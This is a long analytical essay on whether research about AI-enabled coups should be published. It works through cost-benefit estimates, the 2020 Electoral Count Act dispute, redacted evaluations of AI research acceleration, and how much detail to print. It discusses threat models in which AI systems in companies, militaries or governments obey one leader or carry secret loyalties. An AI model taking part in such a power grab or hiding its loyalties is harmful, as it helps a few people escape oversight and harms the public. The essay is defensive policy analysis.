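The 1% baseline was made up, and Davidson, who studies the subject, has been reluctant to supply a better one. When 80,000 Hours asked him how likely it was that a tiny group would seize control of the United States, he replied that "any numbers would be made up", though he was not confident enough to put the chance below 1%.

In the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)* (July 2025), the host asks Davidson about the risk of an AI-enabled coup over the next 30 years. Davidson calls it high and guesses "10% or something" for the United States. He would say around 2% if he ignored AI and considered only existing political trends. He says there is a risk in the next five years too, but gives no number. The transcript appears as The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence,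 w/ Tom Davidson*.

With a baseline of 10%, the benefit becomes 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.20, or 0.001, which is ten times the cost, so the calculation now favours publishing. If only the 8 percentage points that Davidson adds because of AI were counted, the benefit would be eight times the cost.

This result is less solid than it looks because the other guesses must cover 30 years, as Davidson's figure does. A contract corrected this year may not survive that long, and a plotter has more time to come across the text. Davidson also thinks the danger will probably arise and be settled one way or the other within some four-year period, rather than being spread evenly at about a third of a percentage point a year.

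A more serious problem is that the guesses depend on one another. If half of all attempts succeed, a 1% risk of a successful power grab implies about a 2% chance of an attempt, so the original calculation already assumed that practically every plotter would use the text. A 10% risk implies about a 20% chance of an attempt. If practically every plotter still uses the text, the first guess in the estimate of harm rises from 2% to 20%, the estimated harm rises to 0.001, and the harm again equals the benefit.

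Whether the baseline cancels out like this depends on why the risk is higher. Davidson's main reasons are fast AI progress and weak constraints on AI companies and the president. Both make an attempt more likely to succeed. If that were their only effect, the number of plotters would stay the same, which would favour publication. But Davidson also told 80,000 Hours that people rarely consider seizing power when it is hopeless, and would consider it more if AI made it feasible. There would then be more plotters too, which would remove part of the advantage of publishing. So someone who puts the risk at 10% doesn't necessarily have a stronger case for publishing than someone who puts it at 1%, although people on both sides of the dispute tend to treat the size of the risk as decisive.

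The political scientist Gunitsky (2026), in *We're all going to die?*, objects more generally to treating such percentages like the odds of a lottery. Without past cases, a percentage expresses somebody's confidence, so treating it that way creates an illusion of precision. He doesn't object to people giving numbers as long as everyone understands this. He was writing about estimates of human extinction from AI, but his point applies equally well to an unprecedented coup. Davidson gives a fair warning of the same kind with his "or something".

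### Finding the guess that decides the matter

The sum still helps identify which guess the decision depends on. For the invented draft, the researcher can keep the benefit at 0.0001 and estimate the harm from each part separately.

Part A is easy to find out, so the chance that a capable actor would not have known it in time might be 1%. A general point without a target might raise their chance of success by 1 percentage point. The expected harm is then 0.02 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.000002, and the benefit is 50 times as large. The most worrying assumption here is that Part A would not prompt an attempt by somebody who would not otherwise have made one. If it did, and the attempt had a 50% chance of success, the expected harm would rise to 0.0001, which equals the benefit. That seems too pessimistic, since the general idea is already in print.

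Part C gives the opposite result. The head of government might have an 80% chance of failing to assemble such a sequence in time, and a complete sequence might add 20 percentage points to their chance of success. The expected harm is 0.0032, or 32 times the benefit. Publication would make sense only if several of the researcher's guesses were badly wrong.

The calculation helps most with Part B. If there is a 50% chance that the head of government would never have noticed the clause, and knowing about it adds 5 points, the expected harm is 0.0005. That is five times the benefit, but the gap is well within the likely error. The researcher can investigate the 50% figure, though. If a trade journal has already discussed the clause and ministers' offices read that journal, the figure might fall to 5%, and the benefit would then be twice the harm. Spending an afternoon in a library to check this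 would help the decision more than spending another month arguing about whether the risk of a coup is 1% or 10%.

People usually misuse this calculation by working backwards from the answer they want. A researcher who wants to publish can lower one guess from 10% to 3% without feeling dishonest, and two or three such changes will determine the result in any close case. The researcher should therefore write down all six guesses, with a range for each, before multiplying them, and ask a colleague with no stake in the report to do the same separately. The guess on which they differ most is probably the one to investigate. The researcher should also leave the worked figures for Parts B and C out of the published report, because an estimate of how much a particular weakness would help a plotter is itself an attention hazard.

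## Estimating what defenders gain

The break-even calculation assumed a 5% chance that publishing the draft would lead somebody to fix the weakness. That figure is also a guess, but the researcher can check it against the public record. Laws have dates and drafting histories, companies publish their rules, and officials sometimes testify about what they read.

People who favour publication expect the chance to be high because, they argue, institutions rarely repair a weakness until many people understand it. A repair takes time and usually restricts somebody powerful. The legislator who proposes it has to explain the danger to colleagues who have never heard of it, and gets no credit if the danger never arrives. A public analysis provides that explanation and lets critics check it. Similarly, anyone in a company who wants a new limit on the chief executive must convince people who report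 to that executive.

The American law on counting presidential votes is a good test of this argument. Scholars had described its defects in print before lawyers tried to overturn an election, and Congress later changed the law. Private memos from both sides have since been made public.

### A law with known defects

American voters choose electors in each state, and the electors choose the president. Congress passed the Electoral Count Act in 1887, after a disputed election, to govern how it counts the electors' votes. The vice president opens each state's certificate on 6 January. Under the 1887 rules, one senator and one representative could force a debate by objecting together. If a state had sent two competing slates of electors, the House and Senate voted separately on which to count. If they disagreed, Congress counted the slate that the state's executive had certified.

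Edward Foley, an election law professor at Ohio State University, warned in *Preparing for a Disputed Presidential Election* (2019) that the rules for competing slates of electors were ambiguous and open to partisan manipulation. His scenario required no fraud or foreign interference. Ballots counted late tend to favour Democrats, so a Republican could lead in Pennsylvania or Arizona on election night and then fall behind. If the dispute lasted until the inauguration on 20 January, the military might not know who was entitled to the nuclear codes. In the published version (2020), Foley asks Congress to amend the section of the Electoral Count Act that covers disputes. The GroundTruth Project's *How the 2020 presidential election could come down to state lawmakers* describes the scenario as a thought experiment meant to expose holes in the law.

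Foley had named the weakness, the provision and the body that could fix it, but Congress did not act before the election. In Roll Call's *Old law could leave 2020 presidential race in stalemate* (2020), the law professor Derek Muller explained that it was hard for Congress to get very upset because there had been no major problem in over 130 years. A group of 25 legal experts, including Foley, had already assumed in an April report that Congress would not clarify the law in time.

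The Transition Integrity Project tried a more vivid warning in June 2020, when about 100 people, many of them former officials and campaign staff, played out four versions of a disputed election. The project published the results that August. In one game, the team playing Joe Biden's campaign refused to concede after losing. Within weeks, Michael Anton, who had worked in Donald Trump's White House, presented the exercise as a sign that Democrats were preparing a coup. A researcher who publishes a war game of an AI-enabled coup can expect the same accusation, especially if most of the players come from one political camp.

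### What the lawyers took from scholars

Two weeks after the 2020 election, Kenneth Chesebro advised a lawyer for the Trump campaign that Wisconsin's result could stay open until 6 January (*The Real Deadline for Settling a State's Electoral Votes*, 2020). He cited works by Laurence Tribe of Harvard and three other legal writers to argue that the Electoral Count Act might not bind Congress. He adapted his account of the main precedent, Hawaii's two slates of electors in 1960, from a blog post less than four weeks old.

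A second memo, *Important That All Trump-Pence Electors Vote on December 14* (Chesebro, 2020), used published work for public relations. Chesebro argued that Trump's electors should vote in all six contested states and that the campaign should present this as routine. Van Jones and Lawrence Lessig, two prominent liberals, had just written for CNN that both slates in Pennsylvania should meet while the count was unfinished. Chesebro thought Democrats would look like hypocrites if they objected to Republicans doing the same.

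John Eastman, another lawyer working for Trump, used a column that Tribe had written with Neil Buchanan and Michael Dorf. The column explained that a candidate needs only a majority of the electors actually appointed, so Trump could not send the election to the House just by pushing Biden below 270 of the 538 electoral votes, as many commentators believed he could. Eastman's short memo, *January 6 scenario*, applied this rule by proposing that Vice President Mike Pence treat seven states as having appointed no electors. That would leave 454 electors, and Trump would win by 232 to 222.

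The three professors were trying to show that a plan would fail. Dorf on Law's *John Eastman's "I'm Just a Mainstream Constitutional Lawyer" Defense* (2023) recounts that they had imagined state legislatures certifying rival electors, but it never occurred to them that lawyers would use electors no official body had chosen. Anyone who publishes an explanation of why a particular AI-enabled coup would fail takes the same risk, because a plotter can also learn from it what to change.

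These texts probably taught the lawyers less than the citations suggest. Tribe recalls in *Anatomy of a Fraud* that Chesebro had been his research assistant on related constitutional questions and had worked with him on the litigation over the 2000 election. Chesebro therefore already knew much of the material. Tribe also says that Chesebro distorted it, using a passage about Florida's election statutes to make a claim about states in general, and a passage saying that Congress can repeal an old law to justify ignoring a law that Congress had not repealed. Chesebro (2021) nevertheless claimed in *Filibuster talking points* a "strong scholarly consensus" that the Act could not bind the Senate.

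The campaign mainly got a respected name from Tribe, and cutting details from a text does not prevent this kind of uplift. An author can state what the analysis does not support, which at least gives others something to quote in reply. That may not deter anyone, though. The column by Tribe and his colleagues had predicted that Trump's lawyers would call the Act unconstitutional, and Eastman cited the column anyway.

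None of these memos cites Foley, whose article argued for closing the gaps and would have made poor support for their case.

The plan also relied less on the Act's ambiguities than a reader of Foley might expect. In Eastman's longer *January 6 scenario*, Biden wins 306 to 232 whenever Pence follows the Act, and Trump wins only if Pence claims powers that the Act did not give him. A post on Election Law Blog therefore disputes that the memo proved the need for reform, although its writer had long favoured reform for other reasons. But the Cato Institute (2022) blames the crisis on "long-neglected ambiguities" in the election process. Both views have some merit. The old law referred to any paper "purporting to be" a state's return, which gave the unofficial slates some claim to be considered, but the plan's last step required Pence to disregard the law.

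### What the same articles did for Pence's lawyers

Pence's counsel, Greg Jacob, was reading the same literature, but at first it didn't help much. On 8 December he told Pence in a memo, *January 6 Process for Electoral Vote Count* (Jacob, 2020), that scholars disagreed about the vice president's role and that the historical record was "muddy". A vice president who wanted to keep Trump in office could have cited that memo as justification.

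Jacob (2022) writes in *Written Statement of Gregory F. Jacob* that by the time the first lawsuit against Pence arrived on 23 December, his team had analysed the records of every electoral count in American history and every law review article on whether the Electoral Count Act was constitutional. Nobody could then surprise them with an argument, which he says "proved critical" in the days before 6 January. The day before the count, Jacob (2021) listed the provisions that Eastman's latest proposal would break in *Analysis of Professor Eastman's Proposals*. He predicted that if Pence followed the proposal, he would probably lose in court, and that if the courts stayed out, he would be in a standoff with both chambers of Congress.

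The law review articles that Chesebro cited also prepared Jacob, the lawyer who advised Pence against the plan. If scholars had not published their doubts about the Act, Chesebro would still have had his years with Tribe, while Jacob's small team would have had to work out the arguments in a few weeks. Jacob doesn't claim that this preparation decided the outcome. Pence's first instinct was that the framers of the Constitution would never have let one person choose the president, and Jacob says Pence never wavered. A less scrupulous vice president might have read the same articles and relied only on those that supported the plan.

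The planners thought public debate would hurt them. In an email of 23 December, Eastman (2020) agreed with Chesebro that Senate hearings on the Act "could invite counter views", and thought it better for Pence to act boldly and be challenged afterwards. This is some evidence that open discussion favours defenders, though an academic article published a year earlier creates much less scrutiny than a Senate hearing two weeks before the vote.

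### The reform came afterwards

In late December 2022, nearly two years after the attempt, Congress passed the *Electoral Count Reform Act* (2022). The main changes were these:

| Under the old law | Under the new law |
|---|---|
| Lawyers could argue that the vice president decides disputes | The vice president's role is solely ministerial |
| One member of each chamber could force a debate | One-fifth of each chamber must object |
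| Congress could face several slates from one state | Each state submits a single, conclusive slate |
| A legislature could try to appoint electors late if the election had "failed" | A legislature cannot appoint new electors after election day |
| It was unclear how many electors made a majority | The law defines the total |

The first two changes appear in the Office of Senator Collins' *One Pager on Electoral Count Reform Act of 2022*, and the Congressional Record (2022) explains the next two. The last change deals with the arithmetic Eastman used. Protect Democracy's *Understanding the Electoral Count Reform Act of 2022* says the old wording left the law open to "misunderstanding or exploitation", and Foley had written something similar before the election.

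This doesn't prove that Foley influenced the reform. Muller testified that the bill's seven aims were "hardly random", since they matched a discussion draft from February 2022 and a House committee staff report. But the draft came out after the attempt, so its drafters had seen the law nearly fail and also had years of scholarship to draw on.

The timing supports the case for caution. Scholars had questioned the Act in print for about twenty years without changing it, and Chesebro was citing them within about two weeks of the election. Foley's warning came 16 months before the attempt and about 40 months before the reform. If the attempt had succeeded and put its planners in power, Congress might never have passed the reform.

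Supporters of publication can reply that the literature helped prepare Pence's lawyers, and that Congress could agree on detailed changes within two years because specialists already understood the problem. Both replies are reasonable, but the usual argument for publication is that it leads to a fix in advance. Foley's article helped specialists understand the weakness, but it took the attempt itself for everyone else to understand it. One case isn't enough to estimate a rate, but it is a reason to think there is a fairly low chance that publication alone brings a fix in advance.

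It also qualifies the argument by Davidson and colleagues that powerful people will accept safeguards while nobody knows who will be able to seize power. That seemed to happen in 2022, when a Democratic vice president, Kamala Harris, was due to preside over the next count and neither party knew who would win the election. But neither party knew who would win the next election in 2019 either, and Congress ignored the problem then. Uncertainty about who would benefit may make agreement possible, but people also need another reason to treat it as urgent.

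Jacob told the House committee investigating the attack that the old law was already clear about the vice president's powers, and that new laws would make little difference unless leaders were willing to obey them.

### What companies and governments have adopted

Davidson and colleagues ask AI companies to put rules against helping with coups into the documents that describe how their models should behave. They also want AI systems that do AI research to refuse to insert secret loyalties into other models. One of their proposals for governments is a rule that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

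Anthropic has adopted something close to the first proposal. Its January 2026 constitution for Claude forbids Claude, without exception, from helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. It also tells Claude to refuse to help with less extreme illegitimate concentrations of power, even if Anthropic asks. The stated reason is that power grabs have always needed the cooperation of many people, and AI could remove this check.

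Davidson and colleagues had made the same argument nine months earlier, but the timing alone does not show that they influenced the constitution. The constitution does not credit them, and Étienne de La Boétie had already based a sixteenth-century essay on the idea that rulers depend on cooperation. A statement from one of the constitution's drafters, or an early draft citing Davidson and colleagues, would be much better evidence of influence.

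The constitution also covers only Anthropic's general-access models, whereas Davidson and colleagues worry most about military systems and models that a few insiders use privately.

A company's adopting a rule after a report comes out doesn't show that the report led to the rule. OpenAI's charter committed the company in 2018 to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", seven years before the Forethought report. In 2025 its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, added that OpenAI would not allow people to use them to erode participation in civic processes. Because the company had held a broader version of this principle for years, someone who read only the Model Spec might give the researchers too much credit.

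Bills written specifically to prevent AI-enabled coups are hard to find. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, protects employees who report serious dangers and requires the largest developers to assess risks from their internal use of models. Both provisions could help expose a plot inside a company. But the law defines catastrophic risk mainly by deaths and financial losses, so a takeover that caused neither might not qualify. An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, before the Forethought report existed, would also have protected whistleblowers.

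Government statements in late 2026 concentrated on keeping humans in control of AI. On 30 November, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. China's account of a meeting between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump that month also called for human control. These statements address the danger of humans losing control of AI, but a power grab could happen with AI fully under human control, as when a robot army perfectly obeys one president. Burnham's proposed agreement also covers disclosure and independent checks, which could help against both dangers, but none of these statements mentions research on coups.

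So far, this research has most clearly influenced testing and other research. For example, Anthropic has based an audit score on Hall's test, and experiments have cited the Forethought report. These uses help defenders, but they don't stop a head of government from exploiting a vague contract.

### Whether a fix can come in time

If a law takes 40 months to change after a clear warning, publishing a pathway to a power grab may help plotters immediately but defenders only years later. If one AI project gained the year-long lead that Davidson describes, a legislature working at that speed would not change the law until after the lead had ended. A leader who wanted to seize power could also remove existing safeguards.

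Part of the reply is that some defenders can act faster than legislatures. Jacob first discussed the matter with Pence in early December, and his team had read the whole literature by the 23rd. An AI company can change its rules in days, and a procurement lawyer can add a clause to the next contract. These people need the analysis to be available before the emergency, even if nobody acts on it at first. On the problem of removal, Davidson and colleagues argue that no leader could cancel certain safeguards alone, such as government oversight or contract terms that the software enforces.

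This reply works less well for AI than it did for the election. Pence could read articles over the holidays and decide what the law required of him. A military AI system may have to apply whatever order of precedence its developers gave it. Davidson and colleagues describe a scenario in which developers train such a system to follow both the law and the head of state without specifying which comes first. Someone therefore has to do the equivalent of Jacob's work before the system is deployed. Publishing a warning just before deployment might give a plotter an idea while leaving engineers too little time to retrain the model.

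The estimate should therefore take into account how quickly the likely defender can act. A draft about a weakness that only a constitutional amendment could fix offers little protection against a danger two years away, and less than a draft that helps a lawyer correct a single ministry's contract this spring.

### Giving a defender something to do

An author can begin by naming who will act after reading the analysis, what they will do, and by what date. "Policymakers will take the risk seriously" is too vague, because it names neither a particular person nor an action. Foley's article did better, since it asked Congress to amend one section of one statute. But it gave no individual member of Congress a strong reason to spend time on it that year. An author should therefore also ask why the reader would act now and what they would have to give up.

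The answers help to replace the 5% guess with an estimate that the researcher can examine. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a lawyer with authority over the relevant contract reads Part A of the draft, and a 40% chance that this lawyer is persuaded and tries to change the contract. Suppose the lawyer then has a 50% chance of finishing before the head of government's eighteen months are up, and the change has a 50% chance of surviving. Multiplying the four gives 5%. If the institute added a model clause that the lawyer could copy, the chance of finishing in time might rise from 50% to 90%, and the total to 9%.

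The researcher can test the third figure by giving Part A to a procurement lawyer from another country and asking for a corrected clause. If the lawyer produces one in an afternoon, the draft is usable. If the lawyer says that the contract can't change without a new law, or asks what the problem is, the draft describes a danger without helping anyone reduce it.

Part B identifies a clause that one official can correct, but few of its other readers could, so telling that official privately would provide most of the benefit. Part C is harder to justify. The lawyer can fix the order of precedence without knowing the sequence of a plot, and nobody else in the ministry needs it to do their job. Its only defensive use is to persuade people like the early reader who called the danger far-fetched. Persuading that reader is a benefit only if they would then do something, such as vote for an amendment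 or approve a contract. There is no benefit if they are just a colleague who reviews the institute's drafts.

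## Counting the cost of withholding

The researcher may now want to keep Parts B and C private. The break-even calculation included only one downside of withholding them, the loss of the fix that publication might have brought about. Other downsides are easy to overlook because few people complain about not seeing an analysis they don't know exists.

### Errors that outsiders would catch

In 1979 the US government tried to stop *The Progressive*, a monthly magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, a freelance writer with no access to classified documents, had pieced it together from published sources and interviews. He and his editors wanted to show that official secrecy kept the public out of the debate about nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy objected to a draft, and in March Judge Robert Warren granted an injunction against publication.

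Much of the legal argument took place in secret. The magazine's lawyers could read the classified filings but could not discuss them with the editors. The government argued that the important ideas were not public. Theodore Postol, a physicist at Argonne National Laboratory, replied that a physicist could infer the central idea from an encyclopedia article. Then a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a detailed government report on such weapons on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos. The government said somebody had declassified it by mistake, and Warren kept the injunction in place. In September another Madison paper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur, with much of the same information. The government dropped the case the next day, and Morland's article appeared in November.

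Outsiders could correct the government's claims about what was already public only because they knew about the dispute. Morland also made mistakes, and printed errata to his account of the bomb in the December issue. Corrections to Part C would mostly help plotters, so the argument that publishing lets others correct errors applies better to the parts of an analysis that defenders rely on.

One such error concerned how fast AI is speeding up AI research. In an August 2026 report, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version added that it seemed plausible the overall factor exceeded 2. METR, which had read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's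 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. The public learned of this in November, and only because Anthropic had let an outsider see the longer text.

The institute can roughly estimate the value of critics. Suppose it withheld even Part A, with its model clause. If there is a one in four chance that the clause contains a mistake that makes it useless, and public criticism would catch half of such mistakes, then the chance that the clause is sound is 87.5% with critics and 75% without them. Secrecy would therefore lose a seventh of the benefit. A loss of that size could decide a close case such as Part B, but it is much too small to justify publishing Part C, where the expected harm was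 32 times the benefit.

### Work that somebody else repeats

Between 1970 and 1974, mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, worked out how two people can exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. GCHQ told the public in December 1997. By then, American academics had long since discovered the same methods independently, and people were using them to protect internet payments. Because of the secrecy, those academics duplicated some of GCHQ's work, and everyone else would have lost much more if they had failed.

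In November 2018, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that most results of the institute's new research would stay internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them. MIRI worried that its findings might help people build more powerful AI as well as safer AI. Soares also wanted researchers to be free to follow an idea without first judging whether it was safe to share or working out how to explain it to outsiders.

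Two years later, in *2020 Updates and Strategy*, MIRI reported that this line of research had "largely failed". Neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. Secrecy may not have been to blame, since ambitious research often fails even when done openly. But MIRI had described the work only in general terms, so a newcomer with a similar idea could not look up what it had tried or why it had not worked. Larks, a pseudonymous writer who compared AI safety charities for donors each year, also found MIRI very hard to evaluate under the policy. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, though it did not present this large change as a judgment on nondisclosure.

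Secrecy had also affected people inside MIRI before the formal policy. Jessica Taylor, a researcher there until 2017, recalled in a 2021 post that she and her colleagues were told not to ask one another what they were working on, because anyone with a secret project might then have to reveal that it existed. Under such a rule, researchers may duplicate each other's work without knowing it.

Duplicating research on power grabs could itself be dangerous. If three institutes each work out a sequence like Part C because none knows about the others, someone could steal it from any of three places instead of one.

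### Conclusions without the evidence

Davidson's fear that one AI project could gain a year's lead depends on how much AI speeds up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside attempt to measure this at a leading company. The evaluators spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

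Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's stated reason was that the confidential material might help rival developers move faster. METR could disclose that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

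Outsiders could still work out a fair amount. The public version shows a composite benchmark score rising at about 1.9 times its earlier rate, though other reasonable analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Someone who looks only at released models can argue that progress jumped once and then returned to its earlier pace, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that this is hard to maintain once unreleased models are included. A careful reader could therefore conclude that progress has probably sped up, by an uncertain amount. That reader could not check whether anything is about to slow it down, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which is the part a legislator most needs to judge how much time is left.

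Readers tend to fill in redacted material with what they already believe. Mowshowitz, who expected fast progress, thinks METR is implying that the hidden case is stronger than the public one. But a sceptic could just as easily cite METR's statement that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders can't settle which reading is right.

The conclusion therefore rests heavily on METR's judgement and independence. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment, and that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. These disclosures help readers judge how far to trust METR, but they are a poor substitute for seeing the evidence.

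Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked for the full text. On 4 December Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused, though she accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy within a week. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but he did not accept that this prevented the company from showing it to a committee in confidence. He seems right about this. A parliamentary committee does not build AI models, so Anthropic's stated reason applies to it only because a confidential copy could leak.

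The US government has gone further and withheld the rules themselves. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to advanced models up to 30 days before release. In August, officials went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, but Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that they did not plan to publish it. The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

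Most of what the public knows about the White House's AI framework comes from leaks. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework leaves out open models and doesn't clearly define the "state-of-the-art" capabilities that bring a model within its scope. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) adds that it is unclear which "trusted partners" will get early access to models. The secrecy may even weaken the framework, because companies that missed the briefing may not volunteer for a review they know so little about, as people in the industry told Semafor. In June, officials had already told the government's main AI testing unit to pause its public reports on models, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story summarised by Gizmodo. Protect Democracy is now suing four federal agencies for details of the framework, TechRadar reports in *Federal agencies sued amid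 allegations Trump admin could be using AI safety*.

### A private circle that studies coups

In 1964 the US Army began paying for Project Camelot, a large social science study of what causes revolutions and how governments can prevent them. The work was not classified, but the anthropologist Hugo Nutini hid the Army's sponsorship when he approached Chilean scholars about taking part. The Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung, who was working in Santiago and had received his own invitation, told Chilean colleagues that the Army was behind it. Many Chileans concluded that the Americans were preparing to intervene, Chile's congress opened an inquiry, and in July 1965 the US defence secretary cancelled the project. Other foreign researchers then had trouble working in the region.

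The suspicion was understandable. In 1970 the CIA encouraged a coup to keep Salvador Allende from becoming president of Chile. There is no good evidence that Camelot was part of any such plan, but its representative had concealed its sponsor's interests in the matter, so Chileans had little reason to believe a denial.

The Transition Integrity Project published its findings within weeks and was still accused of planning a coup. An institute that studied AI-enabled coups in private would look worse. Suppose it briefed only the head of government and the heads of two AI companies. A journalist who found out would see that a small group had listed the state's weaknesses and shared the list only with the people best placed to exploit them.

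The group could also unintentionally add to the risk of a power grab. Its influence would depend on being the only source of the knowledge, so it would have a reason to keep that knowledge scarce. It would choose which weaknesses a leader heard about. Members who disagreed could appeal to few people other than colleagues who had already agreed to the secrecy.

### When a secret is defensible

Even so, secrecy is sometimes right. Warren reasoned that wrongly stopping the magazine would damage its freedom of speech, while wrongly allowing publication "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He probably overrated the danger, since he himself doubted that the article amounted to a do-it-yourself guide. But he was right that the two mistakes differ, because only the decision to publish is irreversible.

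Secrecy can also make outside scrutiny possible. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the company's safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so the company gives evaluators deep access and lets them report their conclusions. A company that could not redact anything would probably refuse to give outside evaluators access. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if they were necessary to get the assessment at all.

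In *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), the political theorist Dennis Thompson notes that some policies fail if everybody knows the details, yet citizens cannot hold officials to account for a policy they know nothing about. He argues that a government may keep a secret if it has justified doing so in a process that is not itself secret. Citizens can debate whether the police should use unmarked cars, for example, without learning which cars are unmarked.

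By this standard, Anthropic's redactions are partly defensible, because readers know that they exist, what kinds of evidence they cover and what reason the company gave. However, the company decided alone what to remove, and its reason, that the material "could accelerate other developers", describes a commercial loss as well as a danger to the public. In October it announced narrower terms for redactions to the work of a METR team with roughly the same access as Anthropic's own staff. Under these terms, which Dmytro Sizov (2026) quotes on the Ukrainian site InternetUA, Anthropic cannot veto publication, may demand redactions only in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data or model architecture, and must let METR say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. That last right is valuable because it lets readers hear from someone who has seen the missing passage and did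 not choose to remove it.

Withholding the testing framework is much harder to justify. An examiner has good reason to hide the questions from the candidates, but the administration showed its framework to companies it would be reviewing and hid it from everyone else. It may have another reason, such as keeping foreign governments from learning what the tests look for, but the White House declined to comment when Axios asked, so outsiders cannot assess it. The Cato Institute (2026) objects that the approach violates the rule of law. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that is more supportive of regulation, compares it to bank supervision in which outside auditors do not know what counts as a violation.

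Thompson's test has limits for a private institute. He was writing about governments, which voters can remove if they dislike the secrecy, whereas readers of a policy report can only stop believing it. An institute could also adopt a policy, such as "we omit sensitive details", that is vague enough to permit any omission.

### What to publish about what is missing

An author who withholds something should still tell readers that it is missing, why, who has seen it, and when somebody will review the decision. For Part B of the draft, the notice might read:

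> We have left out the details of one case because they could help someone exploit a weakness before the responsible officials correct it. Two procurement lawyers and a retired judge have read the details. The judge thinks we should have published them. We will review the decision by 1 March, or sooner if the officials act.

The notice has to give a reason for withholding that is specific enough for a reader to disagree with, which "for security reasons" is not. It lists the people who read the withheld material by role and leaves out their names, since a plotter could use the names to decide whose computer to break into. It also reports the judge's dissent, which makes the decision to withhold look less certain but gives the public more reason to trust the notice. If the institute has briefed officials or company leaders, it should list them by role too, and say who paid for the work. Project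 Camelot might have met less opposition in Chile if Nutini had disclosed who was funding it.

Part C is harder to handle, because even a notice like this one would be a hazard. Thompson's argument requires the policy to be public, but the institute can meet that requirement without announcing each omission. It can state on its website that it sometimes leaves out material that would mainly help someone carry out a power grab, and explain who makes that decision and how often someone else checks it. The report then doesn't need to mention Part C.

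Someone who did not make the original decision should do the review on a fixed date, because an institute that waits until the danger has passed may wait forever. The main reason to keep Part B secret disappears once the ministry corrects the clause, and the institute can then publish the case as an example for other ministries. No such event is likely for Part C. If the reviewer finds after a year that no defender has needed Part C, the institute should delete the file.

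## Choosing how much detail to print

An author who finds full publication too dangerous and silence too harmful can print a less detailed version. This works only if the author removes the details that plotters need and keeps the ones that defenders need.

### From a weakness to a plan

An analysis can be as general as a vulnerability class, such as "AI contracts often fail to specify whose orders come first", or as specific as an operational plan. Six kinds of detail make a text more like a plan, and for each the author can ask what a defender needs in order to act.

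| Detail | What a defender needs |
|---|---|
| A named target | The name, if they are responsible for it. Everyone else can manage with the type of target |
| The order of steps | Usually just the step that their own safeguard should block |
| Timing | The date by which a fix must be in place |
| Required resources | Which permissions or equipment to restrict |
| Means of avoiding detection | Which records to keep, and who should check them |
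| Evidence that it would work | Enough to show that the weakness exists |

In most rows, the defender and the plotter need related but different information. An auditor, for example, should know that no single person may switch off a log, but doesn't need to know how somebody would do it. The people who build the monitoring are an exception, because they can't test it without some idea of how a person might evade it. There are few of them, so an author can share the details with them privately.

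The six details also differ in importance. Removing the country's name from a plan achieves little, because a head of government who wants to seize power already has a target. Such a leader is less likely to know which weak point to exploit, what order to take the steps in, or how to conceal them.

### Where three published texts fall

The scenarios in the report by Davidson and colleagues are fairly general. Three of them take a few sentences each to show how AI systems in a company, an army or a government could come to obey a leader too readily. They name no real institution, and each depends on a decision that somebody could make differently. A longer scenario about an invented official combines all three risk factors and gives the order of events, but doesn't explain how to do the technical work.

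The Apex AI story in the 80,000 Hours profile has about the same level of detail. Its dates are years apart, and the profile calls it "very stylised".

Alex Kastner's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (2025), written for AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, goes into more detail. The scenario follows the head of an invented company, sometimes month by month. It specifies what access the leader needs and how the leader hides the plot, and its footnotes list alternatives for several steps. It is still well short of an operational plan, because the company is fictional and AI systems that did not exist in 2025 do the technical work, with no explanation of how. As AI improves, the resources the scenario assumes will become easier to get, so the same text will move closer to an operational plan.

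### For and against being concrete

Some of this detail is useful to defenders. The AI Futures Project scenario ends with safeguards based on how the fictional company's own precautions fail. They include oversight that covers every employee and a requirement that models used inside the company follow the same published rules as its other models. A general warning about powerful executives would not have shown why a rule for internal models matters.

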